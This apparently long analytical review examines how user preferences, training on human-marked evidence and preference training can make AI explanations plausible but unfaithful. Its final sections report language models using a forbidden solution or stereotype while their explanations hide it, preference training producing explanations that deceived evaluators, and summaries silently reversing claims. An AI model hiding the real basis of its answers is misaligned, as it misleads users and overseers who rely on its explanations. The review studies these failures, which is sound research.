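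In the comparison between two five-feature models, understandable features barely reduced accuracy, as Rossberg and colleagues conclude. But a smoking model with all 24 features reached about 83% in their preliminary test. Most of the loss in accuracy seems to have come from limiting the explanation to five features, which they did to keep it short.

The two smoking models show that equally accurate models can make the same prediction for different reasons. One person might learn that a model classified her as a smoker because of her GTP level, and another that it was because of her age, and both explanations could be faithful. *X Hacking* (2024) describes how an analyst could exploit this by searching through good models for one whose explanation supports a conclusion chosen beforehand. A drug company, for instance, might look for a model in which its drug appears unrelated to side effects.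 Software that automatically trains and compares many models makes this easy to do, even unintentionally.

*Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) proposes a measure of this risk called explanation hackability. It runs from 0, when all the near-best models share at least one of their most important features, to 1, when they share none. According to the paper, manipulation is impossible at 0 without losing performance, but that seems too strong. Every good loan model might rank postcode among its top three features, but the developer could still choose between a model whose other two are income and savings and one whose other two are age and length of employment.

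A search guided by users' preferences can produce the same result as the dishonest analyst, even if no one is dishonest. Each explanation would be true of the model the developer finally used. Users would be mistaken only if they concluded that the data supported this set of reasons over the others.

### Tuning the model and the explanation together

The effect of ratings is harder to interpret when they can change both the model and the method that explains it. In *Interactive Personalization of Classifiers for Explainability using Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, Chandramouli, Zhu and Oulasvirta (2023) had 12 people rate explanations of a classifier that identified ten breeds of cat and dog. SHAP highlighted the parts of each photograph that had influenced the classifier's answer. Participants rated how much of the animal's body the highlighting covered, how much of its main features,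 and how well it avoided the background. Over 20 rounds, an optimiser used these ratings to adjust two settings for training the classifier and one for dividing the photographs into regions, while trying to keep the classifier accurate.

For most participants, ratings could rise by about 2 points on the 10-point scale with a loss of no more than 2% in accuracy, from around 97%. They also rated the personalised explanations of new photographs higher than those from a system tuned without their ratings.

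But suppose the classifier recognised Chihuahuas by the sofas they sat on. An explanation that highlighted the sofa would be faithful but get low ratings on all three questions. The optimiser could raise the ratings by finding a classifier that relied on the dog, which would be an improvement. It could also raise them by drawing the regions so the highlighting happened to cover more of the dog. Faithfulness was not one of its objectives, so we can't tell from higher ratings alone which of these happened.

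Chandramouli and colleagues ran a second test that partly separates the two. They kept the classifier fixed and personalised only the setting for dividing up the photographs. Ratings still improved overall, mainly for breeds that participants had seen during tuning, but participants' rankings showed no significant preference for the personalised explanations. This suggests that changes to the classifier mattered. But the two tests compared the personalised explanations with different baselines, so we can't say how much of the gain came from each source.

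The study was about personal taste, but its participants had similar tastes. When they were asked afterwards what they had counted as an animal's main feature, 11 of the 12 said its head and the other said its face. If users share expectations, as Herman thought possible, averaging over many of them would not remove the bias, because they would all bias the explanation in the same direction.

### Choosing among rules that are all true

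A developer can also leave the model unchanged and choose among many explanations according to the user's preferences. In *PREF-XAI*, Greco, Karolczak and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to if-then rules that explain a small neural network. They replace the labels in the network's training data with its own predictions, search the relabeled data for rules, and keep only those that agree with the network in every case they cover. Dozens of these rules may apply to a single decision. The user ranks a few of them. A program then infers from her ranking what she cares about and ranks the whole set accordingly. If she is not satisfied, she can rank more rules and the program will try again.

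The program gives each rule $r$ a score:

$$\text{score}(r)=\sum_{j\in r}w_j+w_s\,\text{support}(r)+w_c\,\text{confirmation}(r)-w_l\,\frac{\text{length}(r)}{\text{maximum length}}$$

Each $w_j$ is the value this user places on hearing about feature $j$. *Support* is the share of all cases that the rule covers. *Confirmation* is how much more common the rule's conditions are among cases with the same prediction than among the rest. *Length* is the number of conditions. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The program can find them by looking for weights that reproduce the user's ranking with the widest possible gap between neighbouring rules.

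In the worked example, the network classifies a breast tumour as benign and 15 rules apply (the text says 16, but the table lists 15). From a ranking of ten rules, the program inferred a weight of 0.227 for the uniformity of cell size, 0.192 for normal nucleoli, 0.143 for the uniformity of cell shape, 0.095 for mitoses, meaning dividing cells, and 0.180 for confirmation. Bare nuclei, support and length got no weight. The rule that the paper labels $r_5$ came top:

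$$0.227+0+0.192+0.180\times0.798=0.563$$

Rule $r_7$ has the highest support and the highest confirmation of all 15, but it came only sixth:

$$0.143+0+0.095+0.180\times0.903=0.401$$

If another user had the same weights as this one, but with those for mitoses and cell size swapped, $r_7$ would move from sixth place to first.

| Rule | Features it mentions | Support | Confirmation | Score | Score after the swap |
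|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r_5$ | Cell size, bare nuclei, normal nucleoli | 0.515 | 0.798 | 0.563 | 0.431 |
| $r_6$ | Cell shape, bare nuclei, normal nucleoli | 0.527 | 0.818 | 0.483 | 0.483 |
| $r_7$ | Cell shape, bare nuclei, mitoses | 0.582 | 0.903 | 0.401 | 0.533 |

The network, the tumour and the rules are the same for both users, and every rule is true. Only the selection of rules differs, so one user is told that the tumour is benign because of its cell size and nuclei, while the other is told that it is because of its cell shape, nuclei and mitoses.

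The condition on mitoses in $r_7$ is also empty. It requires a value from 1 to 10, the scale on which the dataset scores every feature, so every tumour meets it. Deleting the condition would leave a shorter rule that covered the same cases. The second user gets the word she wanted to hear but no information from it, much as in a placebic explanation.

The formula favors such additions because each condition adds its full weight to a rule's score, while the penalty for length is small. With the preferences that Greco and colleagues gave their simulated user, the penalty for one more condition is about 0.017, and mentioning any of the nine features except one adds more than that. An extra condition can also lower a rule's support and confirmation, but in the example all 12 rules with three conditions still ranked above the three rules with two.

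In the loan example, requiring perfect agreement would remove the false answer that low earners get refused, because the bank approved 30 of the 300 people earning under £25,000. But the rule "lives in a listed postcode and earns under £25,000" would survive, because the bank refused all 270 people who fit it. Suppose a user gives a weight of 0.2 each to postcode, income, support, confirmation and length. The longer rule scores 0.434 and the plain postcode rule scores 0.360, so the program gives her the rule that mentions income even though she gives income no more weight than the other criteria. That rule is never wrong about the bank's decisions and does mention her postcode, but she could easily conclude from it that a better-paid job would help.

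Greco and colleagues' filter guarantees that a rule agrees with the network's outputs on the data, which they describe as perfect fidelity. As with COMPAS and race, this agreement doesn't prove that the network uses the features in the rule.

All the users in these experiments were simulated. Greco and colleagues gave each one random weights and had it score rules with the same formula that the program was trying to recover. The results therefore show that the program can work out preferences of this form from a short ranking, but not that people have such preferences. It can also get the right answer for the wrong reason. The simulated user in the tumour example cared about support (0.114) and hardly at all about confirmation (0.003), but the program gave support no weight and confirmation 0.180, because rules with high support usually have high confirmation too. It still found the user's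 five favourite rules. (Greco and colleagues report a rank correlation of only 0.41 between the inferred and true orders, but the orders they print differ in just three neighbouring pairs, which gives 0.94.)

*Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) provides some evidence from real people that a program can learn such preferences. After about 30 queries, people chose the best learning method's explanations over those of a standard method in 70.7% of cases, though after ten queries they still preferred the standard ones. A logic puzzle contains no hidden model that an explanation could misdescribe, so the experiment doesn't show whether learning preferences makes explanations less faithful.

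Selecting explanations by preference can also help people. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed people only the parts of a model's reasoning that fitted their preferences. They report promising signs that this reduced over-reliance on the AI, and they attribute some of the benefit to letting people give their own input.

### Accepting less accurate rules

Greco and colleagues reject any rule that is ever wrong about the network. *Biasing Rule-Based Explanations Towards User Preferences* (2025) presents a method that lets quality and preference offset each other. It rests on the idea that people prefer explanations in terms they recognise, so a patient might want to hear about "high cholesterol" where a doctor would want the number. The method takes rules from a few trees in a larger model and links their terms to broader concepts in a map of the subject. Each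 user gives every concept a weight from 0 to 1 for how familiar or important it is. The method then builds new rules and keeps those for which

$$\text{quality}(r)\times\text{preference}(r)\ge\beta.$$

Quality depends mainly on how often the rule is right. Preference is the average of the best weight available for each condition, and $\beta$ is a threshold that the developer sets. In one example, a rule predicts a high income for someone with a PhD who works 65 hours a week, and its quality is 0.83. A user who likes general terms gives a weight of 0.9 to "higher education" and 0.85 to "overtime", so the preference score is 0.875 and the product of quality and preference is 0.73. An expert who likes precise terms gives 0.7 to "PhD" and 0.9 to the exact number of hours, so the product is 0.67. With $\beta$ at 0.7, the method would keep the rule for the first user and drop it for the expert.

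Much of this is translation. Replacing "PhD" with "higher education" makes a rule vaguer and possibly less accurate, since the broader term covers people the original rule did not. But because the method multiplies the two scores, a strong preference can also make up for poor quality. By default, its search accepts conditions that are right only 70% of the time, so the loan rule about low earners, which is right 90% of the time, would pass. On the paper's measure of quality, that rule would score about 0.90 and the postcode rule almost 1. If the applicant gave income a weight of 0.9 and postcode 0.6, the products would be about 0.81 and 0.60, and with $\beta$ at 0.7 only the income rule, which is the false answer, would remain. Herman's term, with $C$ at most 1, could not have produced that result.

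Again, the researchers used ChatGPT instead of real users. They asked it to play two people, such as a medical expert and a patient, and to rate the concepts as each would. On five datasets, the explanations built for each simulated user matched that user's preferences better than the original rules did, but were slightly less accurate. The better match was nearly guaranteed, because the method selects rules for how well they match these preferences. The evaluation measured accuracy against the right answers in the data, so it did not test whether the new rules still described the model they came from. The researchers warn that heavily personalised explanations might hide important details or reinforce existing biases.

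### Does publication favour methods that please users?

In all these methods, someone decides to use people's responses. Herman argues that a whole field could come to fit its explanations to users without anyone deciding to do so. If users' expectations affect how well an explanation method does in a user study, methods that happen to suit those expectations will get the best results. As the field matures, journals and conferences will publish mainly those results, and other researchers will copy the published methods and build on them. After a few rounds of this, the field's standard methods could fit human expectations closely, perhaps without anyone knowing which features made them successful.

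This conjecture has no data behind it, and it assumes that the methods users prefer tend to be less faithful. If user preference and faithfulness were unrelated, publication would still favour the methods users like, but these would be no less faithful on average than the methods researchers discarded. If users tended to prefer more faithful methods, this selection would make published methods more faithful.

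User studies may also be too rare to have this effect. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability or interpretability. Only 253 used terms suggesting that people had helped to evaluate a technique, and 128, or 0.7% of the total, reported some kind of human study. Most published methods can't have been chosen for their user ratings if no users rated them. The share with human studies may be higher among papers that propose a new method, since the keywords would also pick up papers that only apply an old one. A few influential user studies could also have a large effect if hundreds of later papers copied the method users preferred without testing it again, and Herman's argument depends on that kind of copying.

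*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) pooled earlier studies and found a weak positive correlation of 0.194 between explainability and users' trust. A plot of the studies by size and result was roughly symmetrical, which suggests little publication bias. If journals had been rejecting disappointing results, small studies with weak or negative correlations should have been missing, making the plot lopsided. This counts somewhat against Herman, but the pooled result is about whether explainability goes with trust at all, not whether the more pleasing of two methods gets published. A direct test would track methods over time to see whether the ones later researchers adopted had pleased users more, and described their models less faithfully, than the ones they passed over.

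## Training models to agree with human-marked evidence

A developer can train the model until its explanations match what people expect, instead of searching for an explanation that people like. In *explanation-guided learning*, people mark a *human rationale* in each training example. This is the part they consider the proper evidence for the answer, such as the animal in a photograph or the words in a film review that express an opinion. Training then penalises the model when its explanation points elsewhere, which in effect rewards plausibility.

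The usual aim is to stop a model from relying on a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but is unrelated to the intended task. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits, each with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test. On ordinary digits, the same network scored 96%. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant and penalised the network for being sensitive to them, its test accuracy rose to the level for ordinary digits.

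### What the penalty measures

The training procedure minimises a sum of two errors:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}}\bigl(f(x),y\bigr)+\lambda\,L_{\text{exp}}\bigl(e(f,x),m\bigr)$$

The first term compares the model's output, $f(x)$, with the right answer, $y$, regardless of how the model reached that output. The second compares the explanation, $e$, with the human mark, $m$, whether or not the answer is right. The developer sets $\lambda$, the weight on the second term.

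Suppose the prediction error is 0.30, the explanation error is 0.50 and $\lambda$ is 0.2, for a total of 0.40. If training cuts the explanation error to 0.10 and leaves the prediction error unchanged, the total falls to 0.32. It falls by the same amount whether the model has stopped using the shortcut or only its explanation has changed. Ross and colleagues assume that constraining explanations should change a model's behaviour if the explanations describe that behaviour faithfully, which rules out the second possibility.

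Most of these methods explain a model by its *gradient*, which measures how much an output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, give a short proof that some gradients can change while the model's decisions stay the same. A classifier usually computes a score $f_i$ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

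$$p_i=\frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

Adding the same function of the input, $g(x)$, to every score multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels. The probabilities, decisions and prediction error stay the same, but the gradient of each score changes by the gradient of $g$, and $g$ can be almost any function.

For example, suppose a model sorts pictures of shirts and trousers entirely by the colour of a square in the corner. Let $s$ be positive when the colour goes with shirts and negative when it goes with trousers, and let $o$ be the brightness of the garment. The score for shirts is $s$ and the score for trousers is $-s$, so both gradients point to the square. Now suppose we add $g=o-|s|$ to both scores. If $s$ is positive, the shirt score becomes $o$ and the trouser score becomes $o-2s$. If $s$ is negative, the shirt score becomes $o+2s$ and the trouser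 score becomes $o$. The winning score is always $o$, so its gradient points only to the garment. But the shirt score minus the trouser score is still $2s$, so the model still sorts every picture by the square.

This trick doesn't work on Ross and colleagues' method, which uses the gradients of log probabilities, because log probabilities don't change when every score shifts by the same amount. But any gradient describes only the effect of small changes. If the squares come in ten distinct colours, a model's answer could stay the same under slight variations in each colour and still change from one colour to the next. Its gradient for the square would then be zero on every training image, even if the square alone determined the answer. Both examples show only that the loss wouldn't prevent such a solution, not that training finds one.

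### A test with known shortcuts

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested the effects of guidance using images with shortcuts they controlled. They pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained models to identify which of ten kinds of garment each image showed. The shortcut was a coloured square in the upper-left corner in one set of images, the subject of the background photograph in another, and a tint over the whole image in a third. It matched the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. A fourth set had no shortcut.

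The researchers used the garment's outline as the rationale. They computed it from the pictures instead of asking people to draw it, so the marked evidence was close to perfect and careless annotation can't explain a failure. They trained ResNet18, a standard image network, from scratch. They also trained a vision transformer, a newer design that had already learned from a large collection of photographs.

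The four training objectives come from *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022), a method for systems that answer questions about images. Two constrain the model's attributions, meaning the importance an explanation gives to each part of the image. The other two use the rationale to make altered training images.

| Objective | What it adds to training | Accuracy when the shortcut is random | Agreement with the garment's outline |
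|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | A penalty for attribution outside the garment | Small, inconsistent gains | Among the largest gains |
| Alignment | A penalty when the attribution map doesn't match the outline | Small, inconsistent gains | Among the largest gains |
| Sufficiency | Images of the garment alone, with the right answer | Clearest gains, mainly for squares and strong background shortcuts | Modest gains |
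| Uncertainty | Images with the garment hidden, for which the model should favour no answer | Rarely any gain | No consistent gain |

Dembinsky and colleagues measured agreement as the share of total attribution that fell on the garment. Training objectives that constrained attributions raised this share by up to 14 percentage points on average. But these objectives raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average when the researchers assigned the shortcuts at random in the test images. Training on the garment alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

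Even these accuracy gains may be slightly overstated. For each objective and type of image, the researchers trained models with five values of $\lambda$ and reported the one that did best on the test with random shortcuts, so some of the gain could be luck. The small gain from constraining attributions is more striking because this choice of $\lambda$ favoured accuracy over agreement.

The gains in agreement also depended on which method the researchers used to explain the finished model. During training they had used gradients, and agreement improved most clearly for three explanation methods that also use gradients. It improved less, and less consistently, for three methods that cover parts of the image and observe how the output changes. If the model had switched to using the garment, we would expect both kinds of method to show it. The difference suggests that training changed the gradients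 more than it changed the model's use of evidence.

Guidance also did not reliably make explanations more faithful. The researchers tested this by altering pixels in order of their supposed importance and measuring how soon the model changed its answer. With strong background shortcuts, training ResNet18 on the garment alone improved its accuracy and its reliance on the garment, but faithfulness scores fell for all six explanation methods. With the strongest square shortcut, combining all four objectives improved accuracy, reliance on the garment and agreement with its outline, but faithfulness fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the explanation had shifted towards the garment more than the model's reliance had. An explanation that highlights the square can be very faithful to an unguided model that relies on the square.

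### Showing the model one kind of evidence at a time

The researchers also tested what the models relied on more directly. They showed each model the garment on a plain background and recorded its accuracy, then did the same with only the shortcut. The difference is the model's *foreground preference*:

$$\Phi=A_{\text{garment only}}-A_{\text{shortcut only}}$$

A model that names 60% of the garments from the garment alone and 90% from the shortcut alone has a preference $\Phi$ of −30 points, even if its explanation convincingly highlights the garment. The two accuracies need to be reported separately, because $\Phi$ also rises when a model gets worse at using the shortcut without getting better at recognising clothes. The uncertainty objective sometimes lowered both accuracies.

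Without guidance, ResNet18 relied more on the square than on the garment at all three strengths. It relied heavily on the background and the tint only when they matched the garment in nearly every training image. Training on the garment alone gave the most reliable shift towards the garment for squares and strong background shortcuts. It worked less well for the tint, because the tint also colours the garment and remains when the background is cut out.

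The garment-only test favours this objective, because the model was trained on garments against a plain background, which are almost exactly the images the test uses. Its higher score there could partly come from familiarity. The test with random shortcuts helps check this, since it uses full images in which the garment and the shortcut usually indicate different labels. Training on the garment alone did best there too, so its improvement was probably real.

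Improved models often did worse on test images where the shortcut still worked. This drop isn't necessarily a fault, because using the shortcut raises scores on those images. But a developer who has only ordinary test data could see the drop and reject a real correction.

### Where guidance has helped

Penalties on attribution sometimes work much better than they did on the clothing images. Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, used them on models that classify graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. In their artificial data, a small pattern of points determined the class, but the training graphs also contained a purple point for one class and a cyan point for the other. Their penalty is the share of the squared gradients that falls on irrelevant points. If the gradient is 3 for a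 relevant point and 4 for an irrelevant one, the penalty is $16/(9+16)=0.64$. Halving both gradients would cut the penalty from 16 to 4 without the division, but with it the penalty stays at 0.64, so training can't lower it just by shrinking all the gradients in proportion.

Guidance raised average accuracy on graphs without the coloured points for all four designs tested. One design rose from 50.9%, about as good as guessing, to 74.3%. The standard deviation across five training runs was nearly 19 points, so the method was unreliable. On a second dataset, made from handwritten digits, guidance helped three designs and slightly hurt the fourth.

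It isn't clear why these penalties worked so much better than those on the clothing images. One possible reason is that Younesian and colleagues first trained their models for a few rounds on the explanation penalty alone, which may have made the models less likely to learn the shortcut. Younesian and colleagues also warn that correcting an unfaithful explanation may not help.

When training a model to agree with human-marked evidence raises its accuracy, the evidence may not be the cause. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, studied models that answer questions about pictures, using a test in which the common answers differed from those in training. A method called HINT, which trains a model to focus on the regions people looked at, raised accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2%. Training it to focus on irrelevant regions instead gave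 48.0%, and random regions gave 48.1%. A penalty that used no regions and pushed the model's score for every answer towards zero gave 48.9%. All of these penalties probably worked by making the models rely less on which answers had been common in training.

Reich and Schultz (2024) replied in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* that such experiments often test guidance unfairly. The models receive a processed description of the picture, and they can't learn to use the object that people marked if the description leaves it out. Guidance worked much better once Reich and Schultz corrected for this. Ying and colleagues had also found that their combined method improved accuracy with human marks but not with random ones. In their results, predictions were more accurate when explanations were both plausible and faithful, but not when they were only plausible.

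Earlier research on medical images had already given reasons to doubt that better-looking explanations lead to better models. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The X-rays were taken from either the front or the back, and 90% of the training images with pneumonia came from one view. The test images reversed this pattern. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. They used an overlap score from 0 to 1 to measure how closely the explanations matched the regions experts had marked.

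The unguided network had an AUC of 0.20, well below guessing, because it had learned to rely on the view. One method trained the network to respond the same way to an X-ray and to a copy with everything outside the marked region scrambled. This raised the AUC to 0.68, although overlap with the experts' marks fell slightly, from 0.10 to 0.08. Another method penalised gradients outside the marked region and raised the overlap to 0.17, but its AUC was only 0.49. When the view was unrelated to the disease, the first method reduced the AUC from 0.76 to 0.60, so guidance can also harm a model that has no shortcut to unlearn.

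### When the marked evidence is incomplete

On the clothing images, the outline contained everything that identified the garment. People's marks are often less complete, particularly in text. For example, someone might label the review "I wouldn't call it a great film" as negative but mark only "great film". Training a model on the marked words alone would teach it that "great film" is negative.

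*What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) found that the words people mark as evidence don't always contain enough information to predict the answer, and that the models that best reproduced people's marks were not necessarily the most accurate. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) compared how confident four small language models were with the whole text and with only the marked words. The unmarked words often affected the models' predictions, and training the models to pay attention to the marked words gave inconsistent results across six datasets. A model that uses unmarked words may be using evidence that people overlooked or a shortcut, and these results alone don't show which.

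People also disagree about what counts as evidence. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, collected marks from six groups of annotators, balanced by age and ethnicity, on sentiment and common-sense reasoning tasks. The groups differed systematically in what they marked, and 16 language models agreed best with annotators who were older, white or both. A developer who trains a model on one group's marks may therefore train it to share that group's preconceptions.

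### Correction or disguise

A human preconception improves a model when people know something that the training data doesn't show and training makes the model use it. Ross and colleagues retell the case of a model for pneumonia patients that learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of returning to hospital. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma had received better care, but treating them as low-risk would have been dangerous. A doctor who marked asthma as the wrong reason would have been right, even if the corrected model predicted the hospital's old records less accurately.

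Training a model to give the explanations people expect can hide its real reasons if only the explanations change. If a bank retrained its loan model until the explanations pointed to income, it could check whether the model had changed too by hiding each applicant's postcode and measuring how well the model predicts default from income, then hiding income and leaving the postcode. If accuracy is poor with income alone and hardly falls with postcode alone, the model still relies on postcode and the bank has trained its explanations to hide this. If accuracy has risen with income alone and fallen with postcode alone since the retraining, the model has probably changed.

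This doesn't mean the new model is better. To find out, the bank would need repayment records from applicants whose income and postcode predict different outcomes, preferably from a place where the old link between the two doesn't hold.

The test also depends on people correctly separating relevant evidence from irrelevant evidence. Viviano and colleagues point out that marking a region doesn't stop a model from using misleading cues inside it. If a hospital's equipment left a faint trace across the lungs, a model could use the trace and still appear to rely on the lungs. Conversely, if doctors left out a part of the X-ray that did show disease, training the model to ignore that part would improve its test result while removing useful evidence.

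## Language models trained on preferences about their explanations

A penalty on a model's gradient depends on something inside the model, but a judge who rates a language model's written explanation of its own answer sees only the text. Suppose the bank replaces its loan model with a language model that writes a decision followed by a paragraph of reasons. A judge can check whether the paragraph is clear and fits the decision, but not whether it gives the real reason, because the text doesn't record the computation behind the decision. Her ratings therefore measure how plausible the explanation is. Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that plausibility does not correlate with how well an explanation helps people predict a model's behavior.

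Many models write a *chain of thought*, meaning step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. The model produces its answer from both the prompt and these steps, so the steps can influence the answer. But the model can also use information in the prompt that the steps leave out.

### How preferences change what a model writes

Developers usually train a language model to imitate good responses and then adjust it towards responses that people prefer. This adjustment is *preference training*. Asking people about every response would be slow, so developers often use a *reward model*, which scores responses in place of a human judge. It learns from pairs of responses in which people chose one over the other. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer response A to response B depends on the difference between their scores:

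$$\sigma(r_A-r_B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 points more than B, for instance, the formula gives an 88% chance that people prefer A.

In one maths problem from *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025), a man has five tablets and must take one every 15 minutes. He needs 60 minutes to take them all, because he takes the first one straight away. Suppose the prompt also contains the worked solution and an instruction not to use it, and the model writes three responses. The scores here are invented.

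| Response | Source of the answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: "The first tablet is at 0 minutes, so the fifth is at 60." | The solution | 8 |
| B: "The solutions page gives 60 minutes." | The solution | 5 |
| C: "Five tablets times 15 minutes is 75 minutes." | The model's own working | 1 |

The simplest way to use the scores is *best-of-N*, which leaves the model unchanged. The model writes N responses, and the user gets the one with the highest score, which here is A.

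*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, does change the model. It needs pairs of responses, and a developer can make one by taking the highest-scoring response, A, as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring response, C, as the rejected one. Training then minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)}-\log\frac{\pi(C)}{\pi_0(C)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model writes a response, $\pi_0$ is that probability before training, and $\beta$ is a constant. At the start both fractions are 1 and the loss is 0.693. With $\beta$ at 0.1, doubling the probability of A and halving that of C reduces the loss to 0.626.

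Both methods favour A, the only response of the three that misrepresents where its answer came from. The reward model would give the same score to the same words from a model that had worked out the answer itself. The DPO pair leaves out B, however, so it teaches the model to give the right answer but doesn't directly teach it to hide its source. Copying the solution is an easy way to get the right answer.

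### Two tests with a forbidden cue

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether rewards have this effect in two settings. In the maths setting, each prompt contains a "math book" with three algebra problems. The book gives solutions to two of them, including the one the model must answer, and the prompt includes an instruction not to use the solutions. In the stereotype setting, the model chooses a male or female pronoun to complete a sentence, such as one about a client who has heard good reviews of a toolmaker's service. The prompt includes an instruction to give an unbiased answer that doesn't rely on stereotypes about who does which job.

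The researchers first tested which responses a reward model would score highly. For each of 200 maths problems, they had a larger language model write one wrong response and two correct ones, only one of which admitted using the solutions. Correct responses scored higher than wrong ones, but admitting use of the solutions lowered the score. When the researchers removed the instruction from the prompt, correct responses scored highly with or without the admission.

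They then used two public reward models, with 8 billion and 27 billion parameters, to guide Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They repeated the experiments with a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama.

To find out whether the language model relied on the forbidden cue, the researchers removed the cue by replacing the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". Another language model counted how many explanations mentioned the cue. Its labels matched the researchers' on 95% of a sample of maths responses but only 79% of stereotype responses, where it tended to report mentions that weren't there.

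With the 8-billion-parameter Llama and the larger reward model, best-of-16 gave these results:

| Measure | One response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, solution in the prompt | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Correct answers, solution removed | 56.4% | 78.6% |
| Explanations that mention the solution | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Stereotyped answers, profession in the prompt | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| Stereotyped answers, profession removed | 49.1% | 51.5% |
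| Explanations that mention the stereotype | 23.3% | 30.3% |

The "one response" column shows that the model was already using the solution, and almost never mentioning it, before the reward model had any influence. Ferreira and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6% while mentions fell. But selection raised accuracy even more when there was no solution to copy, so most of the rise probably comes from the reward model's ability to recognise right answers. The gap between accuracy with and without the solution shrank from 18.8 points to 15.0, perhaps partly because accuracy was getting close to 100%. Mentions fell by two or three of the 254 test problems, which is within the variation between runs. The smaller Llama's results fit the researchers' account better, because its gap grew from 11.8 points to 17.5, although mentions again fell very little, from 3.0% to 2.2%.

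The stereotype results are clearer evidence that a reward model can make a model more likely to use a forbidden cue. Selection hardly changed the answers when the sentence named no profession, but it made stereotyped answers much more common when the sentence named one. It is less clear that the explanations became more misleading. Ferreira and colleagues point out that mentions of stereotypes rose by only 7 points while stereotyped answers rose by almost 16. However, with best-of-16, naming the profession raised mentions by 22.2 points (from 8.1% to 30.3%) and stereotyped answers by 20.9. On these totals, the explanations mentioned stereotypes about as often as we would expect.

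Ferreira and colleagues also compared individual responses, because totals can't show whether the explanations that mention the stereotype belong to the answers it influenced. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if it didn't mention the cue and the answer was correct or stereotyped only when the cue was present. By this count, unfaithful explanations became steadily more common as N grew. Part of the increase in the maths setting comes from comparing the best of 16 responses with a random response to the prompt without the solution. Choosing correct answers more often would raise the count even if the solution had no influence. This matters much less in the stereotype setting, because selection barely changed the answers when the profession was removed.

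### Results after preference training

For DPO, Ferreira and colleagues sampled ten responses to each training prompt and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. They tested the trained models on a single response, built by choosing the most likely next word at each step, and on the majority answer from 16 samples. These two tests, across two settings and two reward models, gave eight comparisons for the larger Llama.

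In seven of the eight, the model relied on the cue more after training, without a matching increase in how often it mentioned the cue. In the maths setting, for example, the solution raised the accuracy of majority answers by 26.4 points before training and by more than 33 points after training with either reward model, yet almost no explanations mentioned the solution. The share of unfaithful explanations rose from 27.2% to about 34%.

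The results for stereotypes depended on the reward model. With majority answers, training with the larger reward model raised the share of unfaithful explanations from 14.1% to 25.0%, while training with the smaller one lowered it to 9.8%. Across all eight comparisons, the share rose in six and fell in two, though some of the changes were small.

When the model gave a single response to a maths problem, the share of explanations that mentioned the solution rose from 1.6% before training to just over 4% after it, so training didn't simply teach the model to stop mentioning the solution. This makes sense if most of the rejected responses were wrong answers, like C in the example, rather than admissions like B. In one response to the tablet problem, the trained model added up the times to get 150 minutes, noted that 150 wasn't an option, and chose 60 "from given data". A reader might not realise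 that this data was the forbidden solution.

We can't tell from these experiments how much preference training distorts explanations in ordinary use, because both language models were small and both settings were artificial. The instruction also lowered the reward for admissions, and in the maths setting the reward model didn't penalize them without it. Some admissions may be penalized even without such an instruction, since, as Ferreira and colleagues note, most reward models have their own preferences against bias. For example, a model that admitted choosing "her" because nurses are usually women might receive a lower reward.

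No users took part either, and a reward model only imitates human judgement. Some evidence suggests that people can reward misleading explanations too. Ferreira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which preference training led a model to write explanations that deceived human evaluators who were short of time.

The experiments fit Herman's claim about users with a faulty picture of the model. A judge who assumes the model obeyed its instructions will prefer an explanation that fits this assumption to one that corrects it. But the mistaken belief here is about the model's obedience, and the experiments don't test whether training also shifts explanations towards users' beliefs about other subjects, such as how lenders make decisions.

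### Evidence from larger models

Research on larger models is less direct, and its results are mixed. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, studied whether models report a document accurately when they disagree with it. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in the central claim, which the model would agree with in one version and disagree with in the other. They asked models to summarise both versions and measured how much less often the summaries were faithful when the model disagreed.

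The gap grew most during DPO. In the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3, an open model whose intermediate versions are available, it rose from 4.2 percentage points before DPO to 31.2 after. On documents about safety and social bias, the share of faithful summaries fell from 90.9% to 36.3%, while the share that reversed the document's claim without telling the reader rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

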